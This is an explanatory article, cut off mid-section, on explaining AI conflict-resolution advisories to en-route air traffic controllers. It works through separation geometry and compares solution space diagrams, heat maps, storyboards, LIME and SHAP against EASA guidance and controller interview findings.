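# Explaining AI conflict advice to air traffic controllers: visual displays, LIME and SHAP compared

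## Conflicts, advisories and the controller's decision

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart by giving instructions to pilots. Software has long helped them predict when two aircraft will come too close. Researchers are now building systems that also propose the instruction, and some of these use machine learning, whose outputs can be hard to explain even for the people who built the systems. A controller who receives such a proposal has minutes or less to decide whether to pass it on, and an explanation may help. The explanation may be a drawing on the radar display, or a set of numbers showing how much each input contributed to the output, as computed by LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Controllers have tried the drawings with conflict advice in simulators, but most of the evidence on LIME and SHAP comes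 from people doing other work.

### Separation and conflict

En-route control handles flights between airports, as they climb, cruise and begin to descend. The airspace consists of sectors, each with a controller who watches the traffic on radar, keeps aircraft apart, and hands each flight to the next sector at an agreed place and level. Controllers do this by issuing clearances, which are instructions to fly a certain heading, level, speed or route.

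Separation minima set how close aircraft may come to each other. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the course on which NATS, the British air navigation provider, trains new controllers. The minima on that course are 5 nautical miles (NM, 1.85 km each) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft need to meet only one of the two, so they may pass over the same point on the map with 1,000 feet between them, or share a level if they stay 5 NM apart. Above 29,000 feet the vertical minimum rises to 2,000 feet, except in airspace with "reduced vertical separation minima", according to Airservices Australia's *separation standards*. Most commercial flights operate in airspace with these reduced minima, according to *Conflict Detection*, an article in SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety.

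A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. The prediction depends on the closest point of approach (CPA), the moment when the two aircraft are nearest each other. The distance between them at that moment is the miss distance. The CPA usually comes after the first aircraft reaches the point where the tracks cross, because the gap is still shrinking then. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives a rule of thumb for aircraft flying at equal speeds, with no wind, on tracks at right angles. The gap shrinks by another 30 percent after the first aircraft reaches the crossing point, so a controller who wants 5 NM at the CPA needs 7.2 NM at the crossing.

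To find conflicts, a controller first looks for aircraft at the same level, rules out the pairs that are plainly safe, and estimates the miss distance of the rest. Climbing and descending flights take more work because they may meet a conflict at any level they pass through. Strong wind can make a slow aircraft type faster over the ground than a fast one. Some software warns of conflicts automatically. Another common tool, the what-if probe, lets the controller test a clearance before issuing it. According to SKYbrary's article, detection is arguably the hardest part of the job, and resolution is fairly straightforward once the controller has seen the problem. Explaining a solution may therefore add little in a simple case.

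SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* describes the trade-offs of each remedy. Changing level takes the aircraft off its cruising level. Changing speed leaves the route unchanged but takes time to work and needs monitoring. Vectoring, which means giving a pilot a heading to fly, can solve almost any conflict but usually lengthens the flight. A direct route to a later waypoint often shortens the flight, but it may need consent from the next sector's controller and may create a new conflict.

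### An encounter between two aircraft

In this example, two airliners, A and B, are at the same level and both flying at 480 knots, which is 8 NM a minute. On a map marked in nautical miles, A starts at (0, 0) and flies east. B starts at (40, −44) and flies north. Their tracks cross at (40, 0), where A arrives after 5 minutes and B after 5.5. When A reaches the crossing point, B is 4 NM short of it.

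The CPA follows from B's position and velocity relative to A. The relative position at the start is r = (40, −44). The relative velocity is v = (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8) NM per minute. After t minutes B is at r + tv as seen from A, and the length of that vector is smallest at

t = −(r · v) / (v · v) = 672 / 128 = 5.25 minutes.

At that moment r + tv = (−2, −2), so B is 2 NM west and 2 NM south of A, and the miss distance is √8, or 2.8 NM. This is less than 5 NM, so the aircraft are in conflict. The miss distance is 30 percent less than the 4 NM at the crossing point, as the rule of thumb predicts. The distance first drops below 5 NM about 22 seconds before the CPA, which leaves 4 minutes and 53 seconds for the controller to decide and make the radio call, and for the aircraft to turn.

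If B turns, only B's velocity changes, and the same formula gives the outcome of each possible clearance:

| Turn by B | Miss distance | CPA after | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.8 NM | 5.25 min | behind A |
| left 5° | 5.4 NM | 5.0 min | behind A |
| left 10° | 8.0 NM | 4.8 min | behind A |
| right 5° | 0.2 NM | 5.5 min | just behind A |
| right 10° | 2.4 NM | 5.8 min | ahead of A |
| right 15° | 4.95 NM | 6.1 min | ahead of A |

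A left turn of 5 degrees is enough to resolve the conflict, while even 15 degrees to the right is not quite enough. The left turn points B towards A's current position, which A will soon have left, a technique that SKYbrary describes as "aiming" at the first aircraft's current position. A 10-degree left turn moves the crossing point 7.8 NM closer to A but only 0.7 NM further from B, so A passes through it well before B arrives. A right turn moves the crossing point away from A and removes the half minute by which B would have arrived after A. At 5 degrees right, the two aircraft would arrive almost together, and B would pass clear in front of A only with a larger turn.

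These figures assume that B turns instantly at the start and then holds its new heading, that both aircraft keep a constant speed and level, and that there is no wind. In practice, pilots take time to respond and aircraft take time to turn. If B starts the 5-degree left turn more than about 50 seconds late, the miss distance falls below 5 NM. The 10-degree left turn still gives 7.0 NM when B starts it a minute late.

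### What a controller checks before accepting

An advisory is a clearance that the system proposes and the controller may accept, change or reject. Suppose the system advises B to turn left 10 degrees. The table shows whether B will stay clear of A, but not whether B's new track will meet a third aircraft, enter restricted airspace or cross a sector boundary. Someone must also later bring B back to its route and to the level and exit point that the next sector expects.

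NATS also teaches trainees a stricter standard than the separation minima. As Carvell and colleagues explain, traffic should stay separated even if the controller issues no further instructions, because radios fail and people get distracted. A turn that is safe only if the controller gives a second instruction within three minutes does not meet this standard, whatever the miss distance.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) outlines Agent Mallard, a rules-based program that makes these checks unusually explicit. It is designed for airspace with fixed, GPS-guided lanes. Before issuing a clearance, it simulates the next hour of traffic with varied winds, slow pilot responses, and a 15-minute loss of communication during which every aircraft keeps following its last instruction. After each change of plan, it simulates the whole sector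 again to check whether resolving one conflict has caused another. A controller who receives an advisory has to check much the same things, mostly by eye and from experience.

### Three ways of producing an advisory

ARTIMATION, a European project that tried three displays on controllers, used a genetic algorithm to search for ways to resolve conflicts. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Each candidate solution is a full set of trajectories, some altered and some not. The algorithm scores a population of candidates on how long any conflicts last, how long the trajectories are, and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus some weaker ones so that the search does not narrow too early, then mutates and recombines them and scores the results again. For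 A and B, left 5 and left 10 both remove the conflict with a single order, so left 5 would score better because its path is shorter, although many controllers would want more than its 0.4 NM margin. A search of this kind also leaves a record of the trajectories it tried, good and bad, which is useful for building an explanation.

Supervised learning starts from solutions that controllers have already given. In the European MAHALO project, reported by Westin, Borst and colleagues in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers then trained a neural network to match solution space diagrams to the turns that controllers had made. These diagrams show the headings and speeds open to one aircraft and mark the conflicting ones. The network sorted each case into one of sixteen classes of turn.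 Most classes were 5 degrees wide, but all turns of 1 to 10 degrees to the same side shared one class. Left 5 and left 10 in the example above would therefore have counted as the same answer, though one gives 5.4 NM and the other 8.0 NM. A model for the whole group worked adequately on 720 recorded solutions in the first simulation and 1,296 in the second. Models of single controllers did not work adequately because there was too little data, so the team built the "personal" advisories from patterns it found in each controller's repeated solutions. Results for those advisories therefore show the effects of personalised advice but are little guide to how a trained personal model would perform.

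Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good solutions. A program, the agent, tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many runs shifts towards the actions that raise the total. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, give a version small enough to follow. For two aircraft the agent's input is ten numbers, such as the turn each aircraft needs to reach its next waypoint, its distance from the centreline of its route, and the distance between the two. At each step the agent can do nothing or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right. One part of the reward concerns safety:

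(d / 150 − 1) · exp(−(m / 5)²)

Here d is the present distance between the aircraft in nautical miles, up to 150, and m is the smallest distance predicted if nothing changes. The value is never positive, so it works as a penalty. For A and B at the start, d is 59.5 and the penalty is 0.44. A left turn of 5 degrees would reduce the penalty to 0.19, and a turn of 10 degrees would reduce it to 0.05, so this formula favours the wider margin, unlike the genetic algorithm's criteria. Other terms of the reward penalise leaving the route and issuing instructions too often. Training produces a network of weights that contains no list of reasons. In 100 test runs, the better of two such policies still let the aircraft come within 5 NM of each other once, and the other did so nine times.

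Controllers have encountered other designs in trials. MAHALO's second model used reinforcement learning to tune a formula that treats other aircraft as repelling charges and the destination as an attracting one. It mainly adjusted the target separation and how far ahead to act. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes the TAPAS project's system, which projected trajectories 10 minutes ahead. Every 30 seconds, it selected changes of altitude, course or speed, or a direct route to a waypoint.

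### Explanation, conformance and reliance

Here, an explanation is information that comes with an advisory about why the system produced it or why it did not produce an alternative. The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes explanations for developers, for end users, and for the people who govern and maintain a system afterwards, as Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) note in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*. Controllers are the end users and have the least time of these groups.

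Transparency here means how far users can see a system's workings or grounds, but the projects use the word differently. Westin and colleagues define it in much the same way, but also use it to name three displays that show increasing amounts of information. Valle and colleagues use "explainability" for information about a model's inner mechanisms and "transparency" for the ability to present that information so that people can follow it. A finding that transparency did or did not help therefore has to be interpreted in light of what the controllers saw on their screens.

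Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. A display might show B passing 8 NM behind A when the network's output depended almost entirely on the bearing to B's next waypoint. That display would be correct about the traffic but have low fidelity to the network. This may not matter to a controller deciding about this one turn, but it should matter to an engineer assessing whether the network will behave sensibly in future.

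Conformance is how closely an advisory matches the way the controller would have solved the conflict. It can vary independently of transparency. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another MAHALO paper, has a two-by-two table in which high conformance with low transparency yields the reaction "It's doing the right thing, but I don't understand why". This reaction equates the controller's own preference with the right thing, which it may not be. A controller who habitually turns the second aircraft to the right would find right 15 highly conformal, but it would still bring B within 4.95 NM of A.

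Acceptance alone is therefore a poor measure of success. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. With A and B, a good explanation should make a controller more willing to accept left 10 and less willing to accept right 10. An explanation that makes the controller more willing to accept both raises acceptance without helping the controller tell good advice from bad.

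### Use in late 2026

The best-known AI tool in air traffic management helps plan traffic and does not give advice of this kind. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C., and in November it announced an extension to all 22 of its en-route centres, as AVweb reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. SMART combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion and recommend changes to routes and schedules. FAA specialists analyse its output, and local managers decide whether to act on the recommendations. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the tool as a planning layer and leaves separation with controllers. The head of the company that makes SMART likewise said in KUNR's *Do AI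 and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that it is not about automating air traffic control. In the fact sheet, "conflicts" means clashes in traffic planning, a wider sense than a predicted loss of separation.

Controllers' tools mostly detect conflicts without suggesting how to resolve them. According to Carvell and colleagues, Britain's most advanced tools predict conflicts and let the controller test a possible clearance, but don't suggest one. In their companion paper on testing, they make the same claim about tools around the world. That may be too broad, because SKYbrary describes a Tactical Controller Tool, part of some existing systems, that may suggest a heading for one or both aircraft.

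Agents that choose clearances on their own are still being tested in simulation. NATS and its partners in Project Bluebird, a British research programme, have had instructors assess two of them against the trainee syllabus. ARGOS, a system from the European agency Eurocontrol that uses rules of thumb, is still a prototype. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* that human controllers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), working with an AI system in simulation, handled up to 25 percent more traffic than a sector's present maximum.

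## Deciding when a controller needs an explanation and what it must answer

A controller who sees the advisory "B, turn left 10 degrees" may doubt that aircraft A and B are in conflict, or that the turn is safe. The controller may also have had a different turn in mind, or may not trust the system at all. Each case calls for different information, and some of it is not about the model that chose the turn. A designer therefore has to decide who will need an explanation, when they will need it, and what question it must answer before choosing between a visual display and a set of numbers.

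### Four questions about one advisory

To judge whether there is a conflict, the controller can check the predicted miss distance against the traffic on the radar. If a separate program predicts conflicts, analysing the model that proposes clearances won't show whether the prediction is right.

"Is this clearance safe?" is also a question about the traffic, but after the turn, and it includes everything a controller checks before accepting the advisory. The controller can check most of this on a picture of the predicted tracks, whatever method produced the advisory.

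"Why this one and not mine?" is harder to answer because it depends on which turn the controller had in mind. If it was right 15, the answer is that the turn leaves only 4.95 NM of separation. If it was left 5, which is also safe, the answer depends on how the system works. ARTIMATION's genetic algorithm scored its candidates, so its records could show whether left 5 was among them and how it scored. MAHALO's network put left 5 and left 10 in the same class, so it did not distinguish between them. The reinforcement learning agent described earlier could turn aircraft only in steps of 10 degrees, so left 5 was never an option. For the network or the agent, any reason given for preferring left 10 to left 5 would be made up.

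Answering "How does the system behave in general?" requires evidence from many cases: what traffic the developers trained it on, how often its advice fails, and under what conditions. The two reinforcement learning policies in the previous section failed at very different rates, and an explanation of a single turn would not reveal that difference.

Explanations of many single decisions can help here, if an engineer reads them carefully. Mehmeti and colleagues trained an agent to steer one aircraft around a no-fly zone on a grid of 40 by 40 NM. At every step, they calculated how sensitive the value of the agent's best action was to each input. Near the zone, the zone's coordinates were the most influential inputs, and later the distance to the target was. They interpreted this as a shift in the agent's priority from safety to progress. But the zone was always in the middle of the grid, so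 the agent never had to learn how to respond if it moved. Sensitivity to the zone's coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the agent was avoiding the zone.

### What eight controllers said they would need

Researchers in this field have mostly built explanations first and then shown them to controllers. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) started by interviewing eight licensed air traffic control officers (ATCOs) from four countries by video, for two to three and a half hours each. They asked the controllers to imagine a busy sector at peak traffic, in which an AI system had found a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the level of another.

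The researchers then went through 11 goals a controller might have in that situation. They adapted the goals from a general framework whose original examples included estimating house prices and predicting diabetes risk. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the AI's support, whether the controller would need an explanation, and what that explanation should contain. The right-hand column below shows the main question each goal raises.

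| Goal | Controllers who wanted an explanation | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Document the action and its reasons | 8 of 8 | Why this one? |
| Tell a supervisor why it is the safest option | 7 of 8 | Is this clearance safe? |
| Understand different advice for similar conflicts | 6 of 8 | How does the system behave? |
| Learn new ways to solve conflicts | 6 of 8 | Why this one and not mine? |
| Resolve a disagreement with the advice | 4 of 8 | Why this one and not mine? |
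| Improve the advice by changing it slightly | 4 of 8 | Is the changed clearance safe? |
| Weigh the effect on another sector | 4 of 8 | Is this clearance safe? |
| Decide whether to trust a new system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on demand | How does the system behave? |
| Use advice that matches one's own plan | 1 of 8, on demand | None in particular |
| Make sure that the advice is safe | Strong need | Is this clearance safe? |
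| Detect a bias, such as favouring higher aircraft | Strong need | How does the system behave? |

Documentation came out as the clearest need, but the result is less striking than it looks because the goal was to record an action "and its rationale", so a controller could hardly say that no rationale was needed. In several comments, controllers also wanted help with paperwork, such as automatic transcripts, radar playback and references to regulations. Two liked the idea that AI could write the report in a way that protected them, which is different from explaining how the system reached its advice.

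The controllers also gave documentation a low priority. When they ranked 11 goals by importance, documentation had a median rank of 9.25 and reporting to a supervisor 9.5, compared with 1.5 for safety. The differences across the goals were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), but a test on eight people would detect only large differences. Taken at face value, the ranks suggest that a designer who relied only on the head count would put paperwork ahead of goals the controllers considered more important.

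All eight controllers said they would accept advice that matched their own plan, and seven wanted no explanation for it because they already had their own reasons. This fits the MAHALO trials, where conformance had an effect and transparency did not. Skipping the explanation is a sensible way to save time if the controller is right. But a controller who favours right turns could agree with right 15 and never notice that it falls short of 5 NM, so the miss distance still needs checking when the controller agrees with the advice.

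Explanations also looked like a poor way to gain the trust of controllers who doubt a system, and a record of good performance would probably work better. When asked about a new system they didn't yet trust, five of the eight controllers saw no need for explanations, and one controller said that distrust would make people sceptical of any explanation the AI gave.

Fennedy and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it is weak evidence on its own. Only three of the eight controllers held ratings for area control, where en-route conflicts arise. None of the eight saw a working system, had to decide under time pressure, or received bad advice. The counts therefore show what controllers expected to want, not whether an explanation would have improved their decisions.

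### EASA's guidance and who it is for

Fennedy and colleagues quote EASA's definition of explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. An accurate explanation would therefore fall short of this definition if it arrived after the controller had to act.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) distinguishes two kinds of explainability. "Operational" explainability is for people using the system, including controllers and their supervisors. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need to understand the design in more depth and have more time to study it.

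Whether operational users need an explanation depends on how much the system does. Existing design rules are enough at EASA's Level 1A, which includes an improved conflict probe that checks the flight levels a climbing aircraft will pass through. Explanations become necessary at Level 1B, where the system helps the user choose. EASA lists conflict detection and resolution under Level 2A, human-AI cooperation. An advisory seems closer to Level 1B if it does nothing until the controller accepts it, but both levels call for an explanation.

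EASA considers an explanation relevant if the user can judge from it whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA's examples of what an explanation might contain are the goal of the action, the assumptions behind the system's training, the steps of its reasoning or the weight of each factor, the features of the situation that it took into account, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of its data. A display doesn't have to include all of these. Of these, LIME and SHAP estimate only the weight of each factor.

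Two further objectives apply directly to conflict advice. The system should be able to indicate how confident it is in its output, and users should learn when it is operating in unsafe conditions. The radar doesn't show a controller that a model is handling traffic unlike anything in its training data, so the system has to provide this warning.

Reviewing an incident afterwards depends on records. EASA wants the system's operators to be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, and the system's interactions with its user, before an accident or incident. For conflict advice, the records should include the explanation on the controller's screen at the time, since one generated later may differ. EASA also notes that official safety investigations aim to prevent future accidents and do not assign responsibility to individuals. This purpose differs from that of the protective report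 two of the interviewed controllers had in mind.

None of this binds the makers of air traffic systems yet. Issue 2 also notes that the EU regulation on air traffic management has no human factors requirements for equipment design. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) reports that the new text has the same division into operational and development explainability, with accident investigators in the development group.

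In separate, ongoing rulemaking, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to individual fields of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) did not list the second proposal among its recent work and still described Issue 03 as proposed.

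### Choosing when to show it

Two parts of EASA's advice on when to give explanations can contradict each other for conflict advice, because resolving a conflict is a tactical task that can also be urgent. The more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more EASA wants it to come before the decision. But EASA sees no benefit in giving the user an explanation in real time when the situation is time-critical.

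How quickly the controller must decide depends partly on the advisory. B can start a 5° left turn up to about 50 seconds late and still keep 5 NM from A, but it can start a 10° left turn up to about three minutes late. An explanation that takes 30 seconds to read would use more than half of the available time for the 5° turn, but only about a sixth for the 10° turn. That time also has to cover the radio call and the pilot's response, while the controller monitors the other aircraft in the sector.

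Showing an explanation with every advisory helps greatly because controllers see it even when they have no idea that something is wrong. The TAPAS project explained decisions as the system made them, according to the European Commission, and Spanish controllers tried it in real-time simulations. But the explanations add clutter and take time to read. Controllers may also learn to ignore text that appears every time and rarely changes what they do.

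An explanation on demand avoids most of that burden, and EASA wants users to be able to request one. One controller whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic. Another wanted a quick way to see the outcome of accepting the advice. But people press such a button only when they already have a doubt, so the controller who likes right turns would accept right 15 without pressing it.

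The system could instead explain its advice only when the controller disagrees, since the explanation might then change a decision. One controller said it could change theirs completely, but another would mostly reject the advice and move on, with no interest in the reasons. To detect disagreement, the system also needs information about what the controller intends. If it waits for a rejection, the controller has already decided. The controller could enter a plan first, which takes time, or the system could infer one from the controller's past habits, which may mislead.

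EASA describes a version of this for systems that collaborate closely with their users. The system would monitor the user's actions, work out their consequences, and propose alternatives if its own solution differed. It would compare the solutions by time, workload, distance flown and similar measures, and keep its reasons available. This format suits the question "Why this one and not mine?", but it wouldn't catch a mistake that the controller and the system share.

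The best argument for giving reasons before the decision is that the controller issues the clearance and has to answer for it. Seven of the eight controllers interviewed wanted an explanation they could give to a supervisor, which suggests that they expect to be held accountable for advice they accept. If the reasons arrive only in a later review, the controller will have accepted advice they had no chance to examine.

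The argument is sound, but it doesn't require showing the model's workings. A controller can take responsibility for left 10 by checking that it keeps B clear of A and all other traffic, as they would with a colleague's suggestion. For that check, they need the predicted consequences and any warning that the system's confidence is low or that it is outside the conditions it was built for. Every advisory should include these, while the reasons for preferring one safe turn to another can be shown at the press of a button. The case for explaining more gets stronger as advice becomes harder to check, for example when it involves many aircraft or covers a long period ahead, because the controller is then relying on the system as well as their own judgement.

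The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says the workings of AI systems must be transparent and accessible after a failure, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Good records and explanations for investigators can provide that access without adding anything to a busy controller's screen.

Controllers have more time for explanations in training and review than during live work. EASA uses the term "latent" explainability for what users learn beforehand and can later draw on to interpret what the system does. The interviewed controllers were used to learning this way, from instructors who paused a simulation to point at the screen and explain. Two of them thought that explanations of unfamiliar or inconsistent advice mattered more after live work than during it, and controllers in the ARTIMATION trial tended to agree. A trainee could learn in a simulator that a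 system tends to favour small turns, and see the cases in which it fails. But training can only prepare controllers for faults that somebody has already found. If the system misjudges a new kind of encounter during live work, the controller still needs to see the miss distance before deciding what to do.

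## Building a visual explanation on the radar display

A picture on the radar display can show a controller which clearances would keep the aircraft apart, and it can also show how the algorithm chose the clearance it advises. These two kinds of information are easy to confuse, because a drawing of the traffic beside an advisory looks like the algorithm's reason for giving it.

The simplest display shows only the solution. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, describe the version in the ARTIMATION trial. It kept the aircraft's original trajectory in colour, drew the changed one in white and numbered the orders along it. It also showed the smallest distance between the aircraft in yellow, or in orange if it was below 7 NM. The project called this display "Black Box", but a controller can already use the distance to judge largely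 whether a clearance is safe. If the system advised B to turn left 10 degrees, the display would show 8.0 NM. The other displays add information about alternatives, timing or the algorithm.

### The solution space diagram

A solution space diagram is a ring around the symbol of the selected aircraft. A point's direction from the centre gives a heading and its distance from the centre gives a speed, so every point in the ring is a possible clearance. The software marks the points that lead to conflict. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) shows how to construct the diagram in three steps, described below for B in the encounter with A.

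The software starts with B's velocity relative to A. B is 59.5 NM from A and will lose separation if its relative velocity carries it through a circle of 5 NM radius around A. The directions that do so form a cone whose edges just touch the circle. Each edge lies arcsin(5 / 59.5) = 4.8 degrees from the line from B to A, which points 42.3 degrees west of north, so the conflicting directions run from 37.5 to 47.1 degrees west of north. B's present relative velocity, (−8, 8), points 45 degrees west of north, which is inside the cone.

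A controller can order B's heading and speed, but not its velocity relative to A. The software therefore adds A's velocity, (8, 0), to every velocity in the cone. This slides the cone across the diagram without turning it or changing its width, and puts its tip at A's velocity, 480 knots due east.

Finally, the software removes the speeds that B can't fly. If B can fly at 440 to 500 knots, only the part of the cone between the circles for those two speeds remains.

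At 480 knots, the headings from 4.2 degrees left to 15.1 degrees right are closed. A 5-degree left turn is just outside the closed area and a 15-degree right turn is just inside it, which matches the miss distances of 5.4 and 4.95 NM given earlier. The diagram also shows an option that the table of turns left out. B could keep its heading and slow down by 40 knots, because at 440 knots the closed headings ahead of it run from about 1 to 23 degrees right. It would then pass 5.4 NM from A.

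Every other aircraft at the same level adds its own closed area, usually roughly triangular. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, explain how to tell which aircraft each triangle belongs to. The triangle points towards the other aircraft, slightly to one side, and is wider when that aircraft is nearer. A line from the selected aircraft's symbol to the tip of the triangle gives the other aircraft's direction and speed. These cues are not obvious at first sight, and Borst and colleagues warn that people need training before they can use such displays.

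The diagram also changes as the aircraft move. If neither A nor B turns for three minutes, the band of closed headings widens to run from about 10 degrees left to 35 degrees right. A controller who watches the band grow can see that a 10-degree left turn will soon no longer resolve the conflict.

With this diagram, the controller can check whether a turn or change of speed is safe, including a turn the controller had in mind. The diagram does not show why left 10 would be better than left 5, since both are open. Borst and colleagues intentionally left the controller to weigh a wider margin against a shorter route.

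The diagram's most serious omission is altitude. It covers only heading and speed, although Nunes and colleagues call changes of level the most common way to resolve en-route conflicts. Zohrevandi notes in *A Visual Analytics Support Tool for Conflict Detection and Resolution in ATC* that later versions provide altitude information on demand.

The diagram also covers only the next manoeuvre. It shows that B can turn left 10 degrees, but not when B can turn back or whether turning back will cause another conflict. The original design did not show the time left before separation is lost, either. Nunes and colleagues suggest colouring the closed areas by that time and drawing a line towards the aircraft's exit point.

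A related display, the travel space representation, marks the places on the map where the controller could put one extra waypoint. It checks both the path out to the waypoint and the path back to the route. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) says that allowing only one waypoint keeps the display easy to read but may make routes inefficient when several aircraft are in the way.

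All of these drawings depend on accurate positions. The version Borst and colleagues tested took the aircraft symbols from radar but calculated the triangles from ADS-B, which aircraft broadcast to report their own position and movement. Field studies had found ADS-B errors of up to 7.5 NM. If A's reported position lagged that far behind its true position, the diagram for B would show headings from 13 degrees left to 4 degrees right as closed. A 5-degree right turn, which would actually bring B within 0.2 NM of A, would look open, while a 10-degree left turn would look closed.

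An attentive controller might notice a misplaced triangle because it points in the wrong direction. But at more than 50 NM the difference is too small to see, and A and B start 59.5 NM apart. Borst and colleagues added highlighting, so that hovering over an aircraft highlights its triangle and clicking on a triangle highlights its aircraft. This makes mismatches easier to find in heavy traffic, but it doesn't make a small angle visible.

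Controllers already use a display based on the same concept. Zou and colleagues report that the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced LORD (Lateral Obstacle & Resolution Display) in 2024.

### The heat map

ARTIMATION's heat map starts from the trajectories the genetic algorithm tried during its search. The software sorts them into green trajectories, which keep the aircraft more than 7 NM apart, and red ones, which bring them closer than that. It then blurs each trajectory with a Gaussian kernel, which turns a thin line into a band that fades towards the edges. Finally, it adds the bands together and draws contours around the places where many overlap.

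For a long, straight trajectory, the amount added at a distance d to the side is proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the blur. If σ is 1 NM, a trajectory that passes 1 NM from a point adds 61 percent as much there as one that passes straight through it, and a trajectory 3 NM away adds about 1 percent. A wide blur gives a smoother picture, but it also spreads green over places where no trajectory went.

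The 7 NM threshold is stricter than the separation minimum. If B makes a single turn at the start, it must turn slightly more than 8 degrees left for the trajectory to count as green. A 5-degree left turn would be red on the heat map but open on the solution space diagram, and both displays would be correct by their own rule. A controller who reads red as "loss of separation" would reject some legal clearances. Controllers' screens also already use red to mark situations that need immediate action.

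Green and red often overlap, because whether one aircraft's path is safe depends on what the other aircraft does. A's straight path is part of a safe solution when B turns left 10 degrees and part of a conflicting one when B flies straight on, so it gets both colours. Cartocci and colleagues tell the reader to interpret an overlap as meaning that this aircraft can pass here if the other one changes its trajectory enough. The map doesn't show how large that change must be. The algorithm evaluated whole sets of trajectories, but the map adds up the trajectories separately and doesn't show which ones belonged together.

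Along a single path, the colours also show how long the controller can wait before turning the aircraft. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* that this limit is where green ends and red begins.

The density of the colour is harder to interpret, because it depends on where the algorithm searched as well as on what is safe. Suppose it tried 200 left turns of about 10 degrees and five right turns of about 25 degrees, all of which keep B more than 7 NM from A. The green on the left would be about 40 times as dense, and the contours might leave out the right turns. This imbalance is likely because the genetic algorithm's later candidates will cluster around left turns once those score well. The software also filters out candidates it treats as less relevant, to keep the picture clear.

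A blank area can therefore mean that the algorithm hardly searched there. Hurter and colleagues conclude from one of their maps that turning left was the "only possibility" for two aircraft, but the map alone can't establish that. The designer should simulate the turns missing from the map before telling a controller that they are unsafe.

With that check, the heat map is well suited to answering "Why this one and not mine?" Cartocci and colleagues describe a controller who wonders whether an aircraft could turn left when the system advises a right turn. If the left side is red, the map shows that the algorithm tested such turns and they came too close to other traffic. This map colours places where an aircraft could fly, while the similar-looking heat maps made with LIME or SHAP colour the inputs that influenced a model's output.

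### The storyboard

The storyboard replaces the single picture with a short sequence. In their 2022 paper, Hurter and colleagues list up to three parts: the steps of the proposed solution in order, a less efficient alternative, and a "limit solution", which shows what the controller must do if nobody acts straight away.

For A and B, the steps might be that B turns left 10 degrees, passes 8.0 NM from A after 4.8 minutes, and turns back towards its route. The last step shows the return, which the solution space diagram leaves out. The alternative could be a right turn of 25 degrees, with B passing 10.1 NM from A but flying a longer path. Including it would show that another solution exists and that the system ranks it lower.

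The limit picture depends on a distance threshold the designer chooses. For left 10, the latest moment comes about two minutes earlier if the threshold is 7 NM instead of 5. A picture labelled "latest moment to act" should therefore show the threshold used and allow time for the radio call and the pilot's response.

Of the displays described here, the storyboard shows most directly how long the controller has to decide. It is weaker at answering "Why this one and not mine?" because the software chooses the alternative in advance. If the controller was considering a 10-degree right turn, a picture of a 25-degree one doesn't explain why theirs was rejected. To answer the question fully, the system would have to let controllers enter their own clearance and draw a new storyboard for it, which would make it resemble the what-if probe they already have.

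### Relevant aircraft and displayed plans

Project Bluebird's researchers chose a much sparser display after talking to controllers. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it marks the "relevant" aircraft, those that limit what the selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do. In the illustrated version, a green box surrounds the selected aircraft, coloured circles surround the relevant ones, and magenta lines show the agent's plan. A scrolling list in the top right corner shows current and recent clearances.

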